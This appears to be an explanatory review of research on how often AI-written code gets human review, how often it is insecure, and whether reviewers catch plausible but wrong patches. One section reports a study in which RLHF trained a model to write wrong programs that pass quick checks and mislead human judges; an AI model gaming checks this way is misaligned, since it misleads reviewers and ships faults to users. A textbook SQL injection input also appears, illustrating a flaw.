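He and colleagues measured how long merged pull requests across the company took from first commit to merge. The 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten were merged, climbed through 2025 to about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure recovered because fewer changes went through careful review, which remained slower than before.

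To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 48 of every 100 changes get a commented review and take 60 hours each, while the other 52 take ten hours each. The average is 34 hours. Later, only 21 of every 100 get a commented review and take 72 hours each, while the other 79 still take ten. The average falls to 23 hours even though changes with a commented review now take longer, so a manager watching the average would wrongly conclude that the review problem was easing.

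He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. This company's target counted only merged pull requests, so an engineer who spent an hour reviewing a colleague's change got no credit for it and had an hour less for her own work.

### Public projects

Written human review is even rarer on public projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents from AIDev, a public dataset that labels such contributions. All were in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. Of these pull requests, 20,621 had no recorded review and another 7,625 had only automated review, for a total of 84%. People took part in reviewing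 the other 16%.

The share of reviewed pull requests with both human and automated reviewers is 31.1% (4,034 of 12,975), as the paper's table shows, not the 40.34% given in its text. The 84% figure doesn't depend on this share.

Duma and colleagues count any pull request without comments as unreviewed, so their 84% includes silent approvals, where a maintainer may have read the code closely before merging it. Their 16% should therefore be compared with the 21% of pull requests that drew a written human comment at He and colleagues' company, not the 68% that had any human review. On that measure, the company and the public projects have similar rates.

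In repositories where the sample contained pull requests by both agents and people, human participation was 30.1% for the agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's, so the 84% doesn't mainly reflect how people treat AI-written code. Subtracting those repositories from the total leaves about 24,000 agent-written pull requests, with human participation of only about 10%. Some of the remaining repositories may have just one active developer and nobody else to review the code.

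But about 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Excluding instructions to agents and other automatic tools, people left about 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and about 74 per 100 human-written ones. Those totals still include remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so simpler tasks could explain some of the gap. The 9% more human comments at He and colleagues' company also call for caution, since some of those may have been instructions to an agent.

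In the same dataset, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot*, found that reviewers looked less closely at AI-assisted changes from people who didn't know the code than at those from people who did. They separated pull requests that an agent opened under a bot account from those that a person opened after working with an agent, and added 174,567 human-only pull requests from many of the same repositories. To see who knew the code, they checked who had last edited each line just before the project's first AI-assisted pull request, and counted anyone credited with no lines as a non-owner.

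| Merged pull requests | No comment or review from anyone else | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, top half of owners | 61% | 1.0 days |
| Person with AI, non-owner | 87% | 0.2 days |
| Person alone, top half of owners | 15% | 2.3 days |
| Person alone, non-owner | 23% | 3.7 days |

Among owners and non-owners combined, 79% of merged AI-assisted pull requests had no feedback from another person, compared with 19.8% of human-only ones. The abstract of Gao and colleagues gives a figure of about 80% for non-owners, but their table shows 11,817 of 13,618, or 87%. AI-assisted changes from non-owners were merged in a little over four hours on average.

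This finding may be less alarming than it looks, because a "non-owner" may not be a stranger to the project. Someone who joined a project a week after its first AI-assisted pull request, and then wrote half of it, would still count as a non-owner. So might a maintainer who uses two usernames, because Gao and colleagues did not link accounts belonging to the same person. Projects don't usually let strangers merge their own code within hours, so I would guess that many of these changes came from people with permission to merge. The AI-assisted pull requests also came from only 1,797 people, compared with about 24,000 for the human-only ones, so a few prolific developers who merge their own work could shift the average a long way. Gao and colleagues suspect that people gave the agents easy tasks, but they did not analyse the causes.

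By contrast, only 1.3% of pull requests that agents opened under bot accounts closed without any feedback from a contributor. This is probably because of how feedback is counted. The person who assigned the task counts as an outside commenter if the agent opened the pull request, but not if they opened it themselves, however carefully they read the agent's code.

Choices like this affect the result greatly. Gao and colleagues' counts, added up for both kinds of AI involvement, show that about 44% of closed pull requests received some outside human feedback. Duma and colleagues, using largely the same collection, found human participation in 16%. The two teams evidently counted different things as feedback, so neither percentage should be quoted as the rate at which people review AI-written code in public projects.

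### Thinner at one company, slower at hundreds

These results seem to conflict with Chen and Stratton's evidence that reviewers at hundreds of firms were putting more effort into reading code. At He and colleagues' company, most of the growth was in changes that reviewers approved without comment or that no human reviewed.

The most important difference is probably the size of the load. In the Harvard data, pull requests rose by about a third and review labour rose slightly faster. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests rose by 210% and the number of reviewers by 50%. A firm can handle a third more changes by moving some hours from coding to review, but it would struggle to handle three times as many that way, particularly with a target that rewards only output. If this explanation is right, reviewers do more review for as long as the firm can find the hours, and then start skipping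 some of it.

The effect of a heavier load also depends on the rules for review. When a firm requires human approval for every change, extra load must lead to longer waits or quicker approvals. Firms that allow automatic approval, or let developers merge their own work, can also absorb the load by merging changes that no colleague has opened. One firm in the Harvard study tightened its rules after outages, while the company in He and colleagues' study was loosening its own. Public projects rarely have written rules about AI. Gao and colleagues checked documents from 145 repositories that mentioned agents or AI tools by name, and only 19 had any guidance on using AI to contribute.

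Some of the conflict may come from what the researchers counted. UA.News reports that in March 2026 AI agents wrote 23.3% of review comments at the Harvard study's firms. Press accounts don't specify whether that edition's 35% rise in comments per pull request includes comments by AI. If it does, and AI wrote almost none before, then for every 100 earlier comments there were 135 later, about 104 of them by people, and human commenting would have risen by only about 4%. At He and colleagues' company, where bots wrote about half of all comments, a count that included them could have risen even as people commented less. Counting AI comments can't explain all of the Harvard results, because the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back nearly doubled, and Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes those reviewers as human.

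Automated review also seems to have been far less common at the typical firm, though the reports are unclear. According to Infobae, 80% of firms used some form of AI review, but AI agents took part in only 10.8% of pull requests. Automated coverage at He and colleagues' company was 84%. However, UA.News describes the 10.8% as the share of pull requests for which AI agents "were responsible", which might mean that the agents wrote them rather than reviewed them.

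The measures of time have a similar weakness. A change merged without approval has no time to approval, so if a firm merged its easiest changes this way, the average for the harder ones left would be longer even if nobody read them more closely. This is less of a problem for the earlier Harvard figure, the time from submission to merge, because it includes changes that skipped review, which would normally lower the average. Since that figure rose by about half, skipping review was probably much less common at these firms than at He and colleagues' company, or else the remaining reviews slowed down enormously.

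Timing alone doesn't explain the conflict, because the newest Harvard data end in August 2026, four months after He and colleagues' data, and still show slower review. But firms could go through the same stages at different times. At the company He and colleagues studied, review slowed through 2025, and total times fell only in 2026, as more changes skipped human comment. Most firms in the Harvard study could still be in the slow stage. In its post about the early version of that study, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish described pull requests as moving faster. The slowdown may therefore have been recent, although a vendor's summary is weak evidence for a sequence of stages.

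To test this, Chen and Stratton would need to group firms by how long they had used agents and how much their load had risen, then count the pull requests that no person had commented on. The results reported so far include comments per pull request and time to approval, but not human review coverage or the share of silent approvals. The average rise in comments could therefore mean that reviewers look harder at everything, or that they discuss a few changes at length and ignore the rest.

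The findings on how often reviewers send changes back are harder to reconcile. Reviewers at the Harvard firms return nearly twice as many changes. If that is because AI-written code needs more correction, AI-authored pull requests at He and colleagues' company should have gone through more rounds of revision than other pull requests there, but they didn't. The company's developers or automated reviewers may have fixed the obvious problems before a colleague looked. It is also possible that its human reviewers noticed just as many problems but stopped asking for corrections because they had twice as many changes waiting.

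## How often is AI-written code insecure or wrong?

About a third of changes at He and colleagues' company eventually went without human review. The harm depends on how many of those changes had faults and what kind of faults they were.

### A flaw in code that works

Suppose the online shop lets customers look up their orders by email address. A coding agent writes this line, which pastes whatever the customer typed into a command for the database:

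`query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"`

If Ana types her address, she sees her orders. But a visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark ends the address, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. It then looks for orders where the address is blank or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the visitor sees every order in the shop. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the command. The usual fix is to send the address separately from the command, so the database never treats it as an instruction.

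Real customers don't type such things, so the shop could run for years with the flaw. Tests that use ordinary addresses pass with or without the flaw.

Other flaws are harder to spot. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a password-checking function that an agent wrote for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The function accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, but it returns immediately when there is no usable password to compare. The secure version runs a dummy check in that case, so that every reply takes about the same time. With the agent's version, an attacker who times the replies can learn that certain usernames exist and then send their owners fake login pages.

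### The early experiments

GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an early code-completion assistant, in 2021. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested it in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022). They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each of which could naturally be completed in a way that introduced one of 18 well-known kinds of security weakness. Copilot's completions produced 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable. Nobody chose between the suggestions or corrected them, and the experiment didn't compare Copilot with human programmers.

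In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants short security tasks, such as encrypting a message or querying a database, and let 33 of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into steering it produced fewer vulnerabilities. But Perry and colleagues didn't assign anyone to be sceptical, so the sceptics may simply have known more about security.

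*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found a much smaller effect. The researchers asked 58 students to write functions for a shopping list in C, a language where programmers must manage memory themselves. The rate of critical security bugs was at most about 10% higher among students with an AI assistant than among those without one.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. The 40% figure describes Copilot's output on tasks where mistakes were likely, and it can't show whether a person would have done better. The two studies with people compared programmers with and without an assistant, but on different tasks, and the result depends on how often unaided programmers make mistakes. Suppose an assistant's code is flawed 30% of the time. That is triple the rate for unaided programmers if 10% of their code is flawed, as it might be when a good encryption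 library is easy to look up, but almost the same if 28% is flawed, as it might be when students handle memory in C. The samples were also small, with 14 people in Perry and colleagues' comparison group.

All three studies used assistants that are long out of date. Today's agents read whole projects and test their own work, so the early percentages are weak evidence of current rates.

### Benchmarks that score function and security separately

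Newer benchmarks check whether code works and then whether it is secure. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) give models 392 tasks, each of which is to write a small backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. They run functional tests on each backend and then attack it. According to a copy of the *BaxBench* website, 62% of the best model's solutions were incorrect or insecure, and across models about half of the correct solutions were insecure.

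More recent results on a subset of these tasks are better. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), an agent with no reminder about security attempted 28 applications in each of two web frameworks. In one framework, 23 applications worked, and attacks succeeded against 7 of those (30%). In the other, 24 worked, and attacks succeeded against 6 (25%).

Results are worse when agents have to add to a large existing program. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark for this, SusVibes, from vulnerabilities already repaired in open-source projects. For each task, they take the version just before the repair, delete the vulnerable feature, and ask an agent to write the feature from a description that covers only what it should do. They then run the project's functional tests and the security tests that came with the repair. They keep a task only if the vulnerable code passes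 the functional tests but fails the security tests, and the repaired code passes both.

The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 kinds of weakness, in projects that average 236,000 lines of code. The agent that most often produced working code used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its solutions worked for 57% of tasks but were both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions were insecure.

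Endor Labs runs newer models on an extended version of the benchmark with 200 tasks. It sells security tools for coding agents, so it gains if agents look insecure. But its results for Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are close to those of Zhao and colleagues. Endor Labs found that the agent's code worked on 45.3% of tasks and was also secure on 6.1%, compared with 41.4% and 5.9% in the earlier study. The table combines Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with two posts by its researcher Compagna, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026). Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

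| Model and agent | Doesn't work | Works but insecure | Works and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 54.7% | 39.2% | 6.1% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 32.4% | 47.5% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.3% | 41.3% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 17.9% | 48.0% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 12.8% | 49.8% | 37.4% | 57% |

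Google's Gemini 4 Argon, running in the Cursor code editor, scored 29% for working and secure code, according to Endor Labs' *Black Hat 2026* page.

Some of these scores are much lower because Endor Labs counts a solution as a failure if there is good evidence that the agent recalled or looked up the repair. The repairs are public, so a model may have seen them in training or may find them in the project's history. This rule lowers Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4% and its functional score from 92.2% to 73.7%, so the "doesn't work" column includes some code that worked. The rule lowers Fable 5.1's scores much less and doesn't change Astra's.

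Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human programmer had once written insecurely, so the last column doesn't show that more than half of ordinary AI-written code is insecure. On these tasks, people's original failure rate was 100%. The paper's warning that about 80% of working solutions leave a vulnerability applies to tasks like these, and most changes give a programmer fewer chances to create one. But "secure" here means passing tests for a known flaw, an average of 3.5 per task, so a solution that passes may have other flaws.

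Reminding the agent about security helps only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told one agent exactly which kind of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When they asked the agent to predict the likely weaknesses itself, the share that worked fell to 50%. In *Applying Security by Design*, a reminder written to match the tests raised the number of working and secure applications from 16 to 20 in one framework but lowered it from 18 to 15 in the other, where fewer applications worked. With 28 applications per run, differences that small could be chance.

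Agents may write insecure code partly because they need to understand code far from the line they are editing. An old version of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, let anyone on the network read its error log without logging in. Fable 5.1 avoided this flaw after it read the file that serves stored documents and found that those documents skip the login check. Compagna reports that no other combination of model and agent wrote the feature securely.

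Developers can also train models on tasks like these. *SecureVibe* (2026) uses two newer benchmarks, AutoBaxBench and PatchEval-Gen, for training and keeps BaxBench and SusVibes for testing. Using separate benchmarks matters because a model trained on the test tasks might score higher without writing more secure code elsewhere.

### Security in real projects

Unlike benchmarks, *SWE-chat* (2026) examines real sessions with coding agents, in which users decide what to ask for and what to keep. An automatic scanner found security flaws in "vibe-coded" commits, where the user leaves the writing to the agent, at about 3.8 times the rate in commits that people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate in commits that people and agents wrote together. These figures imply that the joint commits had flaws at only about 1.2 times the rate of human ones. Joint commits may have fewer flaws than vibe-coded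 ones because people who write part of the code also correct the agent's part, or because people choose different tasks for vibe coding, such as quick prototypes. A scanner's warning also isn't always a flaw that someone could exploit.

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) found at least one "security smell", a pattern that suggests a risk, in 38.9% of 4,022 agent-written pull requests. The pull requests came from AIDev, the public dataset that Duma and colleagues also used. The figure covers only changes to sensitive files, such as deployment settings and scripts. Two language models labelled the smells. When people checked a sample, about 91% of the models' warnings were correct, and the models had found about 78% of the smells.

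Most of the smells were also fairly mild. About 82% concerned the supply chain, the outside software that a project relies on. A typical example is an instruction to install the latest version of a package instead of a fixed one. This becomes a security problem only if an attacker takes over the package, because the project will then install the attacker's code. *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025) studied older models doing similar work and found insecure actions in 21% of agents' attempts to set up software.

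The most serious smells in Sakib and colleagues' data were passwords and access keys written into the code, where anyone who can read it can use them. Only 74 of the 272 they could classify were genuine. Even though these were agent-written pull requests, the people working with the agents had introduced 50 of the 74, and the agents had introduced 24. Reviewers and automatic tools had flagged just 14 of the 74 before the merge.

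Agents can also add weaknesses while working on security. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) identified 675 security-related changes among more than 33,000 made by agents. Recurring weaknesses included injection, requests that reach files outside the permitted folder, and text-matching patterns slow enough for an attacker to stall a server.

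*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports a more reassuring result: 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests, those that attracted no discussion, left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. This is compatible with the 38.9% because the two studies counted different things. An unpinned package version is a smell but not necessarily a vulnerability, and many silent pull requests presumably never touched a sensitive file. The 98.53% is also a net figure, so a change that removes one vulnerability and adds another counts as no change.

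Two widely quoted figures are weaker evidence than the academic studies because they come from companies that sell tools for catching the problems they measured. Veracode, which sells security scanning, said in 2025 that 45% of code samples from more than 100 models failed its security tests. Like Pearce and colleagues, it used tasks designed to give the models a chance to introduce a known weakness. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, claimed to find about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-co-authored pull requests as in human ones. It used its own product to count the issues, and its sample had only 470 pull requests.

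Published vulnerabilities would be more direct evidence, but nobody can reliably count the ones in AI-written code. The software industry numbers known vulnerabilities in products in a public catalogue called CVE. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that no equivalent system exists for flaws in AI-generated code, and that one would need to record the model and the type of prompt. Without such records, investigators have to find the change that introduced each flaw and check whether someone labelled it as AI-written, so their counts miss flaws in unlabelled AI-written code. These counts may also understate how far a flaw has spread, because a model can repeat the same mistake in many projects when developers make similar requests.

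### Do AI-written changes cause more bugs?

For ordinary bugs, the best direct comparison slightly favours the agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects in AIDev. It split the time between each project's first and last agent-written pull request into four equal periods, and drew equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each period.

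To find bugs, they searched for later commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "crash". They then used a standard algorithm to trace the repaired lines to the commit that had last changed them before the fix. If that commit belonged to one of the sampled pull requests, they counted the pull request as bug-inducing. In the online shop example, the algorithm would trace a fix for the SQL injection to the commit in which the agent wrote the vulnerable line.

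Agent-written pull requests introduced bugs less often in all four periods, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last (p = 0.021). If there were no real difference, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of giving at least one p-value below 0.05. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, which this result doesn't meet. Still, the direction was consistent, and the study gives no sign that agents' changes were worse.

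Mazloomzadeh and colleagues call the size of the difference negligible because it scored 0.068 on a conventional scale. That may understate its importance. If, for illustration, 20% of all pull requests in the last period introduced bugs, a score of 0.068 would mean about 17% for agents and 23% for people. A project manager would care about a difference that large if it were real.

This result might come from the kind of work agents do. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that projects mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, but the study didn't match pull requests by task. Correcting a typo in the documentation rarely causes a bug, whoever does it. The comparison also leaves out rejected pull requests. If reviewers reject more of the agents' bad changes, the agents' merged changes could look good even if agents make more mistakes.

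The share of agents' pull requests that introduced bugs also fell significantly between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers had become familiar with AI-written code or that the agents had improved. But they stopped collecting data in November 2025, so people had less time to discover bugs in later changes, which alone could produce a decline. This time difference affects the comparison between agents and people less, because both groups' pull requests came from the same periods.

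Other studies in the same review are less favourable to AI. Popescu and colleagues looked at about 110,000 pull requests and found that projects kept less of the AI agents' code, and rewrote more of it, than they did with human-written code. Tambon and colleagues examined 333 bugs in AI-written Python. The most common causes were misreading the request and missing unusual cases, both of which can produce plausible but wrong patches. The developers they surveyed considered these bugs the hardest to find and fix.

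These results are consistent with *SWE-chat*'s finding of 3.8 times as many security flaws. The search for bug fixes counts only faults that someone noticed and repaired, while a scanner can flag a security flaw as soon as it's written. *SWE-chat* also includes commits that may never have been reviewed. Agents could easily write code that has no more ordinary bugs than people's code but more security flaws, particularly if users describe what the code should do but forget to say what it must prevent.

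### A falling rate and a rising total

If agents get better at security, a smaller share of their changes will have a flaw, but the number of flawed changes may still grow. In Endor Labs' scores, the insecure share of working code fell from 87% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 57% with Fable 5.1, while the number of insecure working solutions rose from 39 to 50 per 100 tasks. Sonnet 4 failed more than half of the tasks, and a team would normally throw that code away. Fable 5.1 produced working code for most of the tasks, so more of its insecure code would pass the functional tests and reach a reviewer.

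Endor Labs may have adjusted its scoring between the two runs, so the exact increase is uncertain. This effect also has little room to grow, because Fable 5.1 already completes 87% of the tasks. A lower insecure share should now reduce the number of insecure solutions per 100 tasks.

The number of changes has no such limit. At He and colleagues' company, it grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the share of changes with a flaw would have had to fall by 68% to keep the number of flawed changes constant. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where pull requests rose by 35.7%, the share would have had to fall by 26%.

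The next table uses the growth in pull requests and the human review coverage at He and colleagues' company. The flaw rates are invented, and the last row assumes that flawed changes are as likely as other changes to go without human review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Share with a flaw | 10% | 5% |
| Pull requests with a flaw | 10 | 15.5 |
| With a flaw and no human review | 1.1 | 5 |

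The flaw rate halves, but the number of flawed changes rises by 55%, and the number of flawed changes that no person has reviewed more than quadruples. If the company lets only safe kinds of change skip review, fewer flawed changes will go unreviewed.

Rates per line can mislead in the same way. The median pull request at that company grew from 35 lines to 61, so flaws per line would have to fall by about 43% for a typical pull request to contain as many flaws as before.

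Agents also fix old flaws, so software may not become less secure overall even if the number of new flaws rises. The silent pull requests in *The Quiet Contributions* introduced 48 kinds of weakness and fixed 49. If agents add 15 flaws and remove 20 old ones, the total falls by five, but reviewers still have to find the 15 new ones. In the example above, they now have to read 20 changes for every flawed one, up from ten.

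## Do reviewers notice a patch that looks right but is wrong?

A reviewer who opens a flawed change still has to see the flaw. Suppose the online shop asks a coding agent to let customers pay with vouchers, and the agent submits this function:

```python
def apply_voucher(order, voucher):
    """Take the voucher's value off the order, never going below zero."""
    order.total = max(order.total - voucher.value, 0)
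    voucher.spent = True
```

The `max` on the third line turns any negative total into zero, and the last line marks the voucher as used. The agent also submits a passing test in which a £10 voucher on a £30 order leaves £20 to pay.

Then a customer pays for a £30 order with a £50 gift voucher. Her total is correctly zero, but the shop has marked the whole voucher as spent, so she has lost £20. To catch this, a reviewer must ask what happens to the unspent money and know that this shop lets customers keep it. The same four lines would be correct at a shop that doesn't, and this shop's rule is in its terms of sale, outside the pull request.

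The code also looks careful. Without `max`, which a hurried programmer might have left out, the £50 voucher would have produced a total of −£20. Many reviewers would think to check for a negative total. Because the agent handled that case, a reviewer may conclude that the code deals properly with large vouchers.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with "silent" defects of this kind. Participants used a coding agent to write Python functions and could run a set of checks before accepting the result. They could find the defect only by inspecting the code carefully, reasoning about the requirements or running their own tests. Someone who doesn't suspect a fault has little reason to do any of these.

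### Planted vulnerabilities

Researchers have to plant a fault to measure how often reviewers miss it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that registered new users on a website. Most participants were professional developers, and 65% reviewed code daily. The researchers told them to assume that the code passed all its tests.

The code had two vulnerabilities. If a database command failed, the program copied the command, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, into an error log. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. One group of participants received no instructions about security. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of these also had a checklist.

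| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The paper gives 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%. Its headline, that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, is also easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds. Across both vulnerabilities, reviewers found the flaw 12% of the time without the instruction and 54% of the time with it, about four and a half times as often.

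The checklists made no significant difference, even the short one, whose seven items all applied to this change. Reviewers did better when they knew that security was the subject. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment with a similar result. Developers often missed a well-known vulnerability, but many of those who missed it found it after the researchers told them that the change contained one.

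These reviewers could evidently recognise the faults but didn't look for them in an ordinary review. Even when told to look, more than half missed the logged password. Real reviewers might do better on code they know, but they might also do worse, because the people who finished the experiment were probably more conscientious than average. Of the 522 people who opened it, 357 gave up before the end.

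Directing reviewers' attention to one kind of problem may also draw it away from others. Braz and colleagues removed other known faults from the code, so they couldn't measure this effect. In a controlled study cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no more of the serious ones.

### A model that learned to pass quick checks

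Training can also make faults in a model's code harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training may reward answers that only look right.

Wen and colleagues' programming task used algorithm puzzles from a benchmark called APPS. They first watched people judge solutions and found that each person wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. There weren't enough human ratings to train on, so they used an automatic substitute that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle. This substitute agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agreed with each other.

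Ten students with Python experience judged programs that the model wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments. The training barely improved the programs, but the students approved the later ones more often. On puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

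The students worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the original model's, and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that a student wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first test. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The `max` in the voucher patch similarly removes the symptom that a reviewer would check for and leaves the real fault in place.

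These programs also differed from the voucher patch in being hard to read. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic than the original model's programs, so the students gave up on following the code and relied on tests. The students could only judge whether a program was correct, whereas a reviewer at work can send back code that is hard to follow. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 46% named complex logic that they couldn't confidently reason about as a main reason to stop reviewing an AI-authored pull request.

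In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to review a change with a suggested revision that they could accept or reject. The reviewers accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex.

Wen and colleagues' experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used a small model, ten students and a reward that required passing only two easy tests. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the model wrote better programs and misled people far less often. The experiment still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate if its developers reward it for passing the checks a hurried person would make.

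### Does knowing that an AI wrote the code help?

Many companies label AI-written code so that reviewers will take more care with it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tested whether reviewers do by tracking the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before AI assistants were available, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference came from the label, not the code.

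Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages. On one six-line passage, the label added about five seconds to an average of 15. On a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made little difference to the time spent on very short passages.

The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, since longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading. The label didn't change this distance. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly, although several participants said they had been more thorough.

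That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Someone who reads a line three times makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but may understand it better. Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. In their own experiment, they planted faults in all four files, but told participants that they wouldn't assess performance and didn't count the faults people found. So the experiment shows that a label attracts attention, but not whether that attention helps people find faults.

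Experiments that measured decisions have had mixed results on whether labels matter. Singh and colleagues found no significant effect of labelling a revision as human or AI. Rahman and colleagues describe two other studies that did find an effect. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair AI-written code, and those who knew AI had written it put more effort into checking and did better on some measures.

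*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that Tang and colleagues also found developers unreliable at recognising machine-written code without help, so a label at least gives them some information. But the same work warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. At He and colleagues' company, about 90% of pull requests eventually had one, which would have made it almost useless for deciding which changes to check more carefully.

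### What reviewers say they require

In surveys, reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked each practitioner matching questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-authored ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

| Reported practice | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
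| Own reasoning through critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justify approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve but record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Run or inspect tests to check complex logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Work through complex logic in one's head | 56.4% | 46.2% |

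The first and last rows seem to conflict. For AI-authored changes, more people said they approve only after reasoning through the critical cases themselves, but fewer said they work through complex logic in their heads, than for human-authored changes. They may do more of that reasoning with the help of tests or by rewriting part of the code. About 20% reported rewriting code when reviewing AI-authored changes, compared with 11% for human-authored ones. Or they may be describing the standard they would like to meet.

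*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found similar caution. It asked reviewers how willing they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed automatic checks. For all eight kinds of change, more reviewers gave the AI-generated version a lower rating than a higher one. The gap was widest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. For these, 146 people rated the AI-generated version lower and 21 rated it higher. But the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned a human explanation, so the order and wording may have exaggerated the difference.

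Neither survey measured whether stricter reviewers find more faults, and records of actual reviews show little sign of the strictness. If unsure reviewers blocked AI-authored changes more than twice as often as human ones, the AI-authored changes should have been merged less often or gone through more rounds of revision. Neither happened at He and colleagues' company. The company may have been unusually lenient, or its AI-authored changes may have left reviewers with fewer doubts. Saying in a questionnaire that you would block a change is also easier than blocking one that a colleague is waiting for.

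### Why plausible patches get through

Rahman and colleagues asked what makes AI-authored changes harder to approve. Among the 158 people who found them harder, 29% described code that looks clean or convincing but contains a hidden mistake. Reviewers often treat neatness as a sign of care. They have some reason to when the author is human, because a programmer who uses clear names, handles unusual inputs and explains her choices has probably thought about the problem. A coding agent can do all three in a change based on a misunderstanding, so they are much weaker evidence that the change is right.

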